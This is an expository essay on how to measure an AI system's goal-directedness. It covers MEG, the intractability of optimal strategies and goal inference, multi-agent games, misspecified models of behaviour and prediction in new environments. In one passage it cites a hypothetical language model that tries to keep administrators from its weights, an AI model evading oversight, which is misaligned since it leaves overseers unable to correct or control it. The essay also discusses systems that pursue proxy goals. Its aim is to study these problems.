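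The definition also excludes some systems that people might want to call agents. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on unchanged if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning are not agents once their weights are fixed, though the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But an answer about training may not be enough for someone who wants to know what the finished system is trying to do. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because it may change its behaviour when a prompt tells it that its actions now have different effects.

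MacDermott and Everitt worked on both *Discovering Agents* and MEG, and the MEG paper criticises the earlier method. That method gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. It also requires the analyst to label some variables as *mechanisms*, the rules by which other variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. In the mouse and cheese example, the method finds an agent with these labels but not without them. MacDermott and colleagues concede, however, that MEG's main drawback is that its results may not hold when circumstances change. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix this by separating goals that keep predicting behaviour from those that fit only the original conditions, but they leave this to future work.

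## Why the optimal strategy often cannot be computed

The corridors and gridworlds so far have been small enough to solve by hand or on a laptop. Rajcic and Søgaard object that explaining behaviour by the optimal strategy is often computationally impossible, and their argument concerns worlds with several agents. Three tasks of differing difficulty are involved, and an observer may manage one but fail at another: finding the best strategy for a known goal, inferring an unknown goal from behaviour, and finding the best strategy when other agents are also choosing.

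### Polynomial and exponential time

Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the computing time grows with n, the size of the problem's description. They call a problem tractable if a fixed power of n, such as n², bounds the time, and intractable if the time grows like 2ⁿ. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference with figures that correspond to a machine taking 100,000 steps a second.

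| Size of the problem | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of problem that can be solved. A machine a million times faster would finish the problem of size 50 in about three hours, but would need about thirty times the age of the universe for size 100.

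For many problems, nobody has proved that exponential time is necessary. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists and treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

### Finding the best strategy for a known goal

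Finding the best strategy for an MDP is tractable if all its states are listed. In CliffWorld, which has forty squares and four actions, each round of value iteration calculates 160 values. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis show in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the time needed to find the best strategy is polynomial in the number of states.

Adding features to a problem multiplies its states. Suppose the five-square corridor also has lamps, each on or off. Each lamp adds one line to the description but doubles the number of states. Ten lamps give 5,120 states, twenty give about 5 million, and fifty give more than 5 × 10¹⁵. Michael Littman (1997) proved that finding the best strategy for an MDP described by its features in this way takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

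A problem with a huge number of states isn't necessarily hard. If the lamps have no effect on the mouse or the cheese, we can ignore them. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With twenty heaps of up to a thousand objects each, there are about 10⁶⁰ positions. Yet in 1901 Charles Bouton published a short rule for finding a winning move, if there is one, from the heap sizes written in binary. Hardness proofs are about problems for which no such shortcut works in every case.

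The optimal strategy is harder to compute if the system can't see the whole state. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that doesn't know where it is or where the cheese is, but can smell which direction the cheese is in. If its nose is unreliable, its best move may depend on everything it has smelled so far. With two possible smells and twenty steps, that is over a million histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under partial observation is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes all of NP, and computer scientists expect its hardest members to take exponential time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is unlimited. The definition of MEG covers partly observed worlds, but MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms only for MDPs,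 where the system sees the state.

### Solved and unsolved games

Chess on an ordinary board has finitely many positions, so in principle a computer could list the best move for each. Theorists have to consider boards of any size to prove anything about how the difficulty grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) proved that finding a perfect strategy for chess on an n × n board takes time exponential in n. J. M. Robson proved similar results for Go in 1983, under one version of the rule about repeated positions, and for checkers in 1984.

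Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless solved checkers on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They began in 1989 and finished in 2007, finding that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. So a proof that a game is hard on growing boards doesn't show that it can't be solved on the ordinary board. Chess, with something like 10⁴⁴ legal positions, does seem too large to solve the same way, but tables of perfect play exist for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

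Solving a game may not show which move a player will choose, because several moves can be optimal. If the starting position in checkers is a draw, every opening move that keeps the draw is optimal for a player who cares only about the result. A human player would probably prefer one that makes it easy for the opponent to go wrong, but the theory of perfect play assumes an opponent who never does. Chess endings with a known result have the same problem, because a winning player often has several winning moves.

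### Inferring the goal from behaviour

An observer who wants to know which of several possible goals explains some behaviour can weigh them using Orseau and colleagues' method, a form of Bayesian inverse planning. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that the computing time grows linearly with the number of goals. The method is tractable as long as planning for each goal is quick and the list of goals is short.

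Planning often takes a lot of computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) calls computing the optimal plan for every candidate goal "deeply intractable" outside the simplest domains. It proposes assuming instead that the agent plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The observer then only has to extend each hypothetical plan when a new action comes in. Models of limited planning can therefore reduce the observer's computation as well as help explain the agent's mistakes.

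The list of possible goals can also be long. *Infinite Ends* uses a task called Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The paper suggests that when people see an *n* placed on a *g*, they think of words that end that way, such as "song", and consider only those rather than going through the whole list. This should work well in familiar settings, but an observer who does this will miss a goal that nobody has met before, and AI safety researchers are often looking for such goals.

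Lists of candidate goals grow fastest when a system can have several goals at once. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He rejects a sour apple and happily eats a candy bar. She infers that he wanted both to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet. Earlier models of goal inference allowed the actor to have one goal, to change it, or to pursue subgoals that serve it. Blokpoel showed that these models are all tractable, but that finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard.

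The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a case of goal inference. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition holds if at least one of up to three simple statements about the variables is correct. Blokpoel replaces each variable with a goal that the actor either has or lacks, and each condition with an action that occurs exactly when the condition holds. For example, a mouse might leave its nest if it wants cheese, doesn't want warmth, or doesn't want company. If the observer sees every action occur, any combination of goals that accounts for all of them solves the puzzle. Three goals give only eight combinations to check, but fifty give about 10¹⁵.

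In this proof, the observer knows how probable each action is for any combination of goals. The difficulty of inferring the goals is therefore additional to the difficulty of finding the best strategy for each.

Blokpoel and colleagues later studied which restrictions make the problem easier, and Zeppi and Blokpoel report the results. Here a goal can have several values. Hunger, for instance, might be great, moderate or slight.

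| What is limited to small numbers | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions, and goals pursued at once | No |
| Observed actions, available actions, and values of each goal | No |
| Goals pursued at once and values of each goal | Yes |
| Values of each goal, if the best explanation is also highly probable | Yes |

Watching fewer actions doesn't help, because a single action can depend on all the goals at once. Limiting the number of goals isn't enough either, since five goals with a thousand values each still make 10¹⁵ combinations. (Blokpoel's thesis had concluded that it was enough.)

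Both tractable cases require each goal to have few values. Zeppi and Blokpoel examined the idea that culture makes people easier to understand because imitation, teaching and norms lead them to behave alike. They found that some of these processes might limit how many goals people pursue at once or make actions less ambiguous, but that no known cultural process limits the number of values a goal can have. Observers of AI systems have a similar problem, because they can always think of another condition to add to a goal. With twenty conditions, each present or absent, a goal has about a million variants. An experimenter who lists four balloons as the only possible goals makes the inference easy by assuming that the goal is on the list.

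MEG's search for an unknown utility function needs no list of goals, but its repeated planning also takes a lot of computation, as MacDermott and colleagues concede. For larger problems, they suggest estimating the values by sampling. The result would be an approximate lower bound on goal-directedness, so a system could score low because it has no such goal, because the search missed it, or because the estimate was poor.

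### Two mice and two cheeses

In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end, but neither knows where the cheese is. Each mouse smells the cheese, observes the other's decision and decides where to move, and both decide at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the graph of this situation contains cycles, which makes the problem computationally intractable.

A smaller game makes it easier to see what a second mouse changes. Two mice, *a* and *b*, choose at the same time between a large cheese worth 2 and a small one worth 1. Each mouse gets the cheese it chose unless both chose the same one, in which case they fight and get nothing. The table lists *a*'s utility first, then *b*'s.

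| | *b* goes for the large cheese | *b* goes for the small cheese |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* goes for the large cheese** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| ***a* goes for the small cheese** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mouse on its own should always take the large cheese. With two mice, the small cheese is *a*'s best choice if *b* goes for the large one, and its worst choice if *b* doesn't. So an observer who sees *a* head for the small cheese can't tell whether this is a success or a mistake without knowing what *b* does.

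Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria in which one mouse always takes the large cheese and the other always takes the small one, and a third, mixed equilibrium in which both choose at random. To find the mixed equilibrium, let *q* be the probability that *b* goes for the large cheese. Mouse *a* then expects 2(1 − *q*) from the large cheese and *q* from the small one. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so 2(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 2/3. By symmetry, *a* also goes for the large cheese with probability 2/3. The mice choose the same cheese five times in nine, and each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 that the mouse with the small cheese gets in the other two equilibria.

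In the mixed equilibrium, every policy for *a* has the same expected utility, 2/3, if we treat *b* as part of *a*'s environment. Mouse *a*'s MEG score for the goal of getting cheese is therefore 0, as it would be in a maze without cheese, even though *a* is playing as a cheese-seeker should in this equilibrium.

One remedy is to apply the soft-optimal model to both mice together, so that each responds softly to the other's actual probabilities. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed this in 1995 as *quantal response equilibrium*. If both mice have β = 1 and behave alike, each goes for the large cheese about 57 percent of the time, and this approaches two-thirds as β grows. In that limit, the model predicts a mouse in the mixed equilibrium better than a coin toss does by 0.06 per choice, which makes a hundred of the mouse's choices about 290 times as probable under the model as under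 random choice. Changing the cheeses gives further evidence, because mice in the mixed equilibrium should go for the large cheese five times in six if it is worth 5 instead of 2.

Sometimes the observer does not need to find an equilibrium. If *b* is known to go for the large cheese nine times in ten whatever *a* does, then *a* expects 0.2 from the large cheese and 0.9 from the small one, and finding its best strategy is an ordinary single-agent problem. The answer is reliable only while *b* keeps behaving the same way, which it would soon stop doing if it learned or noticed *a*'s habits.

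### From cycles to intractability

Rajcic and Søgaard draw their two mice as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Such a network can't contain cycles by definition, because the probability of the whole situation has to be the product of each variable's probability given its causes, and a cycle rules this product out. A cycle therefore only means that the modeller has chosen the wrong kind of graph. It doesn't show that the answer takes long to compute.

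The cycle also arises because the example, oddly, has each mouse see the other's decision before making its own, even though both decide simultaneously. If they decide at the same moment, neither can see the other's choice, so no arrow should connect the two decisions and there is no cycle. If each sees the other's previous move, the arrows run forward in time, which also removes the cycle.

Rajcic and Søgaard then discuss *multi-agent influence diagrams*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed for such cases. An influence diagram has different nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, and in the multi-agent version each decision and each utility belongs to one agent. In the game with two cheeses, each decision has an arrow to each utility, and the diagram has no cycle.

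Koller and Milch use a separate *relevance graph* to show which decisions have to be solved together. It connects two decisions if choosing well at one requires knowing the strategy used at the other. The relevance graph for the two cheeses has a cycle, because each mouse's best choice depends on the other's strategy. We therefore have to solve for both mice at once. This took one line of algebra, so a cycle doesn't necessarily make a problem intractable.

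(Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a cooperative version, in which both mice benefit whichever of them finds the cheese. They infer that *a*'s utility doesn't depend on *b*'s decision. But if *b* can find cheese for both of them, it does.)

Koller and Milch break a game into smaller games and find an equilibrium for each. Rajcic and Søgaard's better argument is that this work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If twenty mice each choose between two cheeses, there are over a million possible outcomes, each with a utility for every mouse. A mouse that can distinguish ten smells and has two actions has 1,024 strategies, even without randomising.

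Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the full table of utilities is available. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this is true even for games with two players. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving every problem in that class. Two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss are easier, and standard methods solve them in time polynomial in the size of the table. Two mice racing for a single cheese that one of them is sure to get are playing a game of this easier kind, although Rajcic and Søgaard use competing mice to illustrate the difficulty.

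Even computing the equilibria may not be enough to predict what the players will do. In the game with two cheeses, we know all three equilibria, and each leads to a different prediction. The observer still has to find out which one, if any, the mice have settled on.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a case in which mouse *b* sees mouse *a* walk away from the cheese. Mouse *a* may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To respond well, *b* needs a model of *a*, and if *a* is bluffing, that model has to include what *a* thinks *b* will do. *Interactive influence diagrams* represent this by giving one agent a node that contains candidate models of the other, and those candidates can contain models of the first agent. With ten candidates at each level, four levels make 10,000 chains of models.

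The answer may also depend on where the chain stops. In the game with two cheeses, suppose *a* thinks that *b* chooses by tossing a coin. Then *a* expects 1 from the large cheese and 0.5 from the small one, so it goes for the large one. If *b* expects this, it goes for the small one. If *a* expects that, it goes for the large one again. Each further step reverses the prediction, and the chain never reaches the mixed equilibrium.

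An observer predicting people may need to work through only the first few steps of their reasoning. Rosemarie Nagel (1995) ran a guessing game in which the winning number depended on everyone's guesses, and found that most participants reasoned only one or two steps ahead. Other kinds of systems may reason fewer or more steps, so the observer needs evidence about each kind.

Small social cases are manageable. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, uses inverse planning in MDPs with several agents to model how people infer that one agent is helping or hindering another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that accounting for mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model. Their example with two mice doesn't establish this, though the worry is reasonable for large groups and deep chains of belief. They add that failing to measure goal-directedness would not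 show that it is absent, since the model might be inadequate.

### Easy cases of hard problems

A hardness proof shows that no algorithm is fast on *every* input. It doesn't show how many inputs are hard or whether they come up in practice. A maze with thousands of squares may still have one obvious route to the cheese. Goal inference becomes tractable under Blokpoel and colleagues' restrictions, and checkers has been solved at the size people play.

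Relying on cases where the optimal strategy is easy to compute means giving up generality. Anyone who attributes a goal by its optimal strategy has to show that the case at hand is one of these, and a method's success on small grids doesn't show that for a server or a city. If we can compute the optimal strategy only in simple environments, we will learn only how goal-directed a system is in those environments, which may not be representative.

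### Approximate strategies

An observer may not need the exact optimal strategy to predict what a player will do. Strong versions of Stockfish predicted human moves in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, although nobody has solved chess. But without a solution, we can't say how often the engine's choice is the best move, except in endgames covered by tablebases. A player who departs from the engine's choice might be making a mistake or might have found a better move.

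Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that replacing the optimum with an approximation also changes the theory. They criticise cognitive scientists who claim that the mind solves an intractable problem and then propose a heuristic to explain how, meaning a fast method whose answer sometimes differs from the correct one. When the answers differ, the two claims make different predictions, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. They recommend revising the claim about which problem the mind solves. For a chess program, this means replacing "it plays the best move" with "it plays the move that this kind of search finds".

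In response to the suggestion that a good heuristic rarely goes wrong, van Rooij and colleagues argue that every fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, assuming P ≠ NP. If one failed on only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and so obtain a fast method that never failed, which the assumption rules out. This does not rule out heuristics that rarely fail. A heuristic that failed on one input in a million at every size would fail infinitely often, and most observers would be happy to use it. But they could have no guarantee that the errors stop once they have checked enough cases.

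Blokpoel cites a proof that even approximating the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is intractable in general, so an observer can't assume that a slightly less accurate goal inference will take little computation.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who defend rational models of cognition, respond to intractability by denying that people perform the calculations. A bird's wing approximates an optimal aerodynamic design although the bird knows no aerodynamics, and people can similarly behave *as if* they had worked out the best action. This sounds much like Dennett's view. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues reply that the problem remains, because some physical process still has to produce the behaviour. If no algorithm can produce the optimal answers in a realistic time, there is no reason to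 think a brain can. Claims that nature does better, for instance that soap bubbles find the shortest network connecting a set of points (an NP-hard problem), have turned out to be unfounded.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a system's behaviour matches the optimum on all inputs, but a weaker one to the more modest instrumentalist claim that the goal picks out a useful pattern with exceptions. Because the system has computational limits too, it doesn't reliably follow an optimal strategy that is too hard to compute. An observer who can't compute that strategy may therefore not be missing much about what the system will do. But the observer then has to work out which approximation the system uses, which requires knowledge of its abilities or its inner workings. An instrumentalist who accepts approximation thus gives up some of the advantage of predicting from the goal alone.

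### Forced moves

Predicting a choice is easy when one option is far better than the rest. If a chess player captures a queen and the opponent can safely recapture, almost anyone can predict the reply. Suppose recapturing is worth nine pawns more than each of the 29 other moves. A soft-optimal policy with β = 1 per pawn recaptures 99.6 percent of the time. If the best move is only a tenth of a pawn better than each of the others, the same policy chooses it 3.7 percent of the time, barely more often than a random player would.

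An observer can therefore predict a move without solving the game when a short calculation shows a clear advantage, and make no prediction otherwise. But the observer learns little about the system's goal from forced moves. A player who wants to win, one who is content with a draw, and one who just wants the game to last will all recapture the queen. Their different goals would lead to different moves in quieter positions, where the best move for each goal is hard to find.

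### Predicting who will win

One can also predict the outcome without predicting any of the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would choose the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is the better player, because it implies that Kasparov will probably win.

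An observer can use chess ratings to predict how well a player will score without knowing which moves are good, because the ratings are calculated only from past results. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points. Outcomes can also be evidence of a goal. If two players were evenly matched and never drew, a given player would win twenty games in a row only about once in a million tries, so such a run suggests that the winner is trying to win and is unusually good at it.

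Predicting only the result gives up the connection between goals and actions. The formal measures score individual actions, so they no longer apply. The observer also learns nothing about how the system will reach its goal. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example of a language model that tries to keep administrators from its weights, someone might correctly predict that it will succeed without knowing which of its actions to prevent. The prediction also depends on one side being clearly stronger. An observer who knows only that two equally good players both want to win can't predict which of them will.

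## Why a near-optimal system may be far from the intended goal

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a system that almost perfectly follows the optimal strategy for its designers' intended goal may not have that goal, or even one much like it. Their reason is that a departure from the optimal strategy in parameter space can lie almost arbitrarily far from the target goal in conceptual space. They state this in one sentence, without proving it or defining conceptual space, so readers have to reconstruct the argument for it.

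The argument can fail in three places. First, a small change in a model's parameters may greatly change its behaviour. Second, the goal inferred from that behaviour may be wrong, because two systems that act almost alike may be pursuing different goals. Third, a formal goal may not match what people mean by it.

### From parameters to behaviour

Suppose the mouse in the one-turn corridor had a single adjustable number, *w*, for a brain. The mouse multiplies *w* by 1 if the cheese is on the left and by −1 if it is on the right, then turns left if the result is positive and right otherwise. With *w* = 0.01 it always finds the cheese, and it behaves the same way with *w* = 1,000. With *w* = −0.01, a change of only 0.02 from the first setting, it always turns away from the cheese.

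Distance in parameter space is therefore a poor guide to distance in behaviour, whether the parameters are close together or far apart. This is also true of larger networks. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, can change many of a network's parameters while its output stays exactly the same.

But the mouse's sudden reversal depends on a hard threshold. Suppose the mouse instead turns left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−result)). It then finds the cheese 50.25 percent of the time with *w* = 0.01 and 49.75 percent of the time with *w* = −0.01. To find the cheese almost every time, it needs a *w* of about 5, which gives 99.3 percent. Shifting that *w* by 0.02 changes the success rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A tiny parameter change therefore has very little effect on a single smooth choice. Larger effects require a threshold,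 or a long run of choices in which an early one affects all the rest.

### One changed move

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG can give two almost identical policies very different scores. For example, suppose a mouse stands between an east maze and a west maze. Each maze has ten corridors in a row, with cheese at one end of each corridor. The mazes are equally good for a cheese-seeker, so the soft-optimal policy enters each with probability ½ whatever the value of β. This mouse always turns towards the cheese in the east maze, but in the west maze it turns either way with probability ½.

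If the mouse starts by going east, that step adds nothing to its score for getting cheese, and each of the ten perfect turns adds ln 2, for a total of 6.9. If it starts by going west, it scores 0. A full description of either policy covers 41 situations: the start, and two possible cheese positions in each of twenty corridors. The policies agree in all of them except the start.

The scores differ because MEG averages over what the system does, so a maze that the mouse never enters has no effect on its score. Experimenters can correct for this by placing the mouse in each maze. They would find that both versions perform excellently in the east maze and randomly in the west. This wouldn't explain why performance differs between the mazes (the west maze might be dark), but experimenters would no longer attribute a goal to one version that the other lacks.

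What counts as a small change also matters. If the mouse picks its maze by tossing a coin, it gets the cheese in three quarters of its turns and scores 1.3. As the probability of going east rises from 0 to 1, the score rises smoothly from 0 to 6.9. The two extreme policies look almost identical only because the step on which they completely disagree is just one of 41.

### The lamp and the cheese

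The mazes show that changing behaviour in one place can greatly change a score. A system can also behave almost perfectly for the intended goal while pursuing something else.

Suppose designers want a mouse that seeks cheese. One mouse always goes to a lamp, which stands at the same end of the corridor as the cheese in 99 percent of trials. Another mouse wants the cheese but is clumsy and turns the wrong way 20 percent of the time. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the lamp-seeker's expected utility is 0.98 and the clumsy mouse's is 0.6. Judged against the optimal strategy for getting cheese, the lamp-seeker looks better, even though the designers wanted a cheese-seeker.

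MEG also scores the lamp-seeker higher for cheese than the clumsy mouse. The same calculation as before gives the lamp-seeker 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 + ln 2, or 0.64, and the clumsy mouse 0.19. What happens if the experimenters move the lamp?

| Lamp is at the cheese's end | Lamp-seeker gets cheese | Its MEG for cheese | Clumsy mouse gets cheese | Its MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
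| 99% of trials | 99% | 0.64 | 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% of trials | 50% | 0 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0% | 0.69 | 80% | 0.19 |

The clumsy mouse's behaviour stays the same in all three settings. The lamp-seeker goes from nearly perfect to useless, and then to the worst possible. (Its score rises again in the last row because MEG treats perfect avoidance like perfect pursuit.)

The measure can find the right goal here. In the original setting, the lamp-seeker scores 0.69 for the lamp and 0.64 for cheese, while the clumsy mouse scores 0.19 for cheese and 0.18 for the lamp. But the observer has to think of the lamp as a candidate and see some of the rare trials in which the lamp and the cheese are apart. A run of 100 trials has a 37 percent chance of including no such trial, in which case both goals predict the lamp-seeker's every turn perfectly and tie at 0.69. The observer needs about 300 trials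 for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Clumsiness makes the two goals harder to tell apart. After a hundred trials that match the averages exactly, the lamp-seeker's turns are about 270 times as probable under the lamp hypothesis as under the cheese hypothesis. The clumsy mouse's turns are only 2.3 times as probable under the correct goal as under the other, because an ordinary mistake looks the same as a trip to the lamp.

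Deliberately moving the lamp is much faster than waiting for a rare trial, but someone must first suspect that the lamp matters. Researchers have trained networks that behave much like the lamp-seeker, so the problem also occurs in real systems.

### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

In the lamp example, the observer may infer the wrong goal because they never considered the right one. An observer who does consider the right goal can still infer the wrong one if they are slightly mistaken about how goals lead to behaviour. This matters in practice because nobody has an exact model of how people, or trained networks, make mistakes.

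Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study an observer who assumes such a model and picks the goal that makes the recorded actions most probable. They prove that in any task with continuous actions, and for any record of actions, there could be a person who departs from the model as little as we like but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible. This can happen even when each recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

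In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The goal depends on a parameter θ: if θ is near 0, low numbers bring the highest reward, and if it is near 1, high numbers do. Suppose the observer records a single choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact the person's θ is almost 0, and the choice came from a quirk of people with such a low θ, who choose numbers in a tiny interval around 0.99 a billion times as often as the model predicts. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the quirk comes up less than once in a thousand choices, so the person's behaviour hardly differs from the model.

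Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be a major worry, since the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Their main result is more encouraging. If the assumed and actual policies are both "strongly log-concave" in the goal's parameters, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most a constant times the divergence between the two policies. Roughly, this condition requires that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate the condition.

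The guarantee can also be very loose. One bound covers the divergence that results when people discount the future more steeply than the observer thinks. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of up to 7.3, although the divergence between a completely predictable choice among four actions and a random one is only 1.4.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that small errors in the model of the human are usually tolerable. In simulated gridworlds, a traveller could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable goal, and the observer had to infer how much more valuable it was. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from the way a player steered. They simulated players who misjudged the physics and players who were still learning, and also collected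 games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position improved as the assumed model came closer to the human policy, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a disastrous one in the inferred goal.

In each experiment, however, the observer already knew that the player wanted to land on a pad and had to work out only a single number, the pad's location. The experiments don't test whether an observer can work out what kind of goal a system has, which an observer of the lamp-seeker would have to do.

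The way the model is wrong may matter more than how wrong it is. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that assuming soft-optimal errors led to very poor inferences about simulated people who were irrational in some other way, such as being short-sighted. The inferences were often much better when the observer knew the type of irrationality but misjudged its degree.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looked for the exact conditions under which each behavioural model tolerates error, but it treated two goals as either equivalent or different. The newer work uses a distance between goals that runs from 0 to 1. Two goals are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and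 at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. (Skalse and Abate put unrelated goals at about 0.5, but their formula gives 0.71 for two reward functions at right angles.)

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the soft-optimal one, can guarantee that the inferred goal is accurate if the observed policy is even slightly off. Their proof covers a very broad set of candidate goals, but three dishes are enough to show the problem. One mouse values cheese at 100, bread at 90 and seeds at 0. Another values cheese at 100, bread at 0 and seeds at 90. With β = 1, each mouse chooses something other than cheese only about once in 22,000 meals, so their policies are practically identical. Yet by Skalse and Abate's formula their goals are 0.82 apart, which is further apart than two unrelated goals would be.

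The observer can tell the mice apart only by those very rare other meals, so a tiny disturbance can mislead the observer. Suppose the first mouse's paw slips towards the seeds once in 10,000 meals. An observer who treats the slips as choices will infer that the mouse likes seeds slightly more than bread, though it doesn't value seeds at all. While there is cheese, this mistake makes no difference to the predictions. When the cheese runs out, the observer will expect the mouse to eat seeds about two times in three, but the mouse will eat the bread.

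A small error about how strongly a system discounts the future can cause the same kind of problem. Suppose an inferred goal gives 910 points for entering a certain square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 at the moment of entry, so it cancels the reward and the agent ignores the square. An observer who believes that a mouse has this discount factor can therefore add the scheme to any goal without changing how well the goal fits the mouse's behavior. But if the mouse's discount factor is really 0.90, the penalty counts as only 900, and each visit is worth 10 points. If getting the cheese is worth 1 point, the inferred goal is now mainly about visiting the square.

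Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the distance between the true and inferred goals 0.5 or more. So can any error in the probability that each action leads to each state. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred utilities.

They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared difference between reward parameters. Multiplying every utility by ten makes that difference large without changing which policies are better. A very weak liking for cheese and a very weak dislike of it are opposite goals, but this measure puts them close together. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single goal fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

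But Skalse and Abate concede that they analyse the worst case, where a single awkward pair of goals makes a method count as unreliable. If we have good reason to think that the true goal is simple, and we consider only simple goals, we can rule out the scheme of points and fines, and inference may be much safer. Both teams have proved that small errors *can* be disastrous, but neither has shown how often they are.

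### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the system maximises a known utility and has learned exactly what its actions do in its training environment. Its behaviour elsewhere also depends on what it believes would happen there, and its past behaviour may not reveal those beliefs.

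Their example is an AI that chooses between treatments A and B to make patients healthy. Patients' blood pressure can be at one of two levels. In training, 40 percent of patients are at the first level, where B makes all of them healthy and A only half. Suppose the AI is then used for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at the first level. Which treatment will it choose?

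The training data don't show how the other 60 percent of patients would respond with their blood pressure at the first level, so the AI may not choose B, even if we expect it to. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both match the training data exactly, so an AI would behave identically in training whichever one it believed. In the first model, B makes 80 percent of the new patients healthy and A makes 20 percent healthy, so an AI that believed it would choose B. In the second, B makes 40 percent healthy and A makes 80 percent healthy, so an AI that believed it would choose A.

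The 40 percent of patients who were at the first level in training contribute 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. B could be better for everyone in the remaining 60 percent, or worse for everyone. So the AI may believe that B's overall advantage is anything from −40 to +80 points, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. The uncertain group would have been smaller if the first level had been more common in training, with the same effects. If more than two thirds of patients had been at that level, B's advantage would be positive on every model consistent with the data, and the observer could be certain that the AI would choose B.

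Bellot and colleagues prove that, when a change sets a variable to a fixed value, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when another decision is better under every model of the world that fits the observations. Watching the system in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however long the record.

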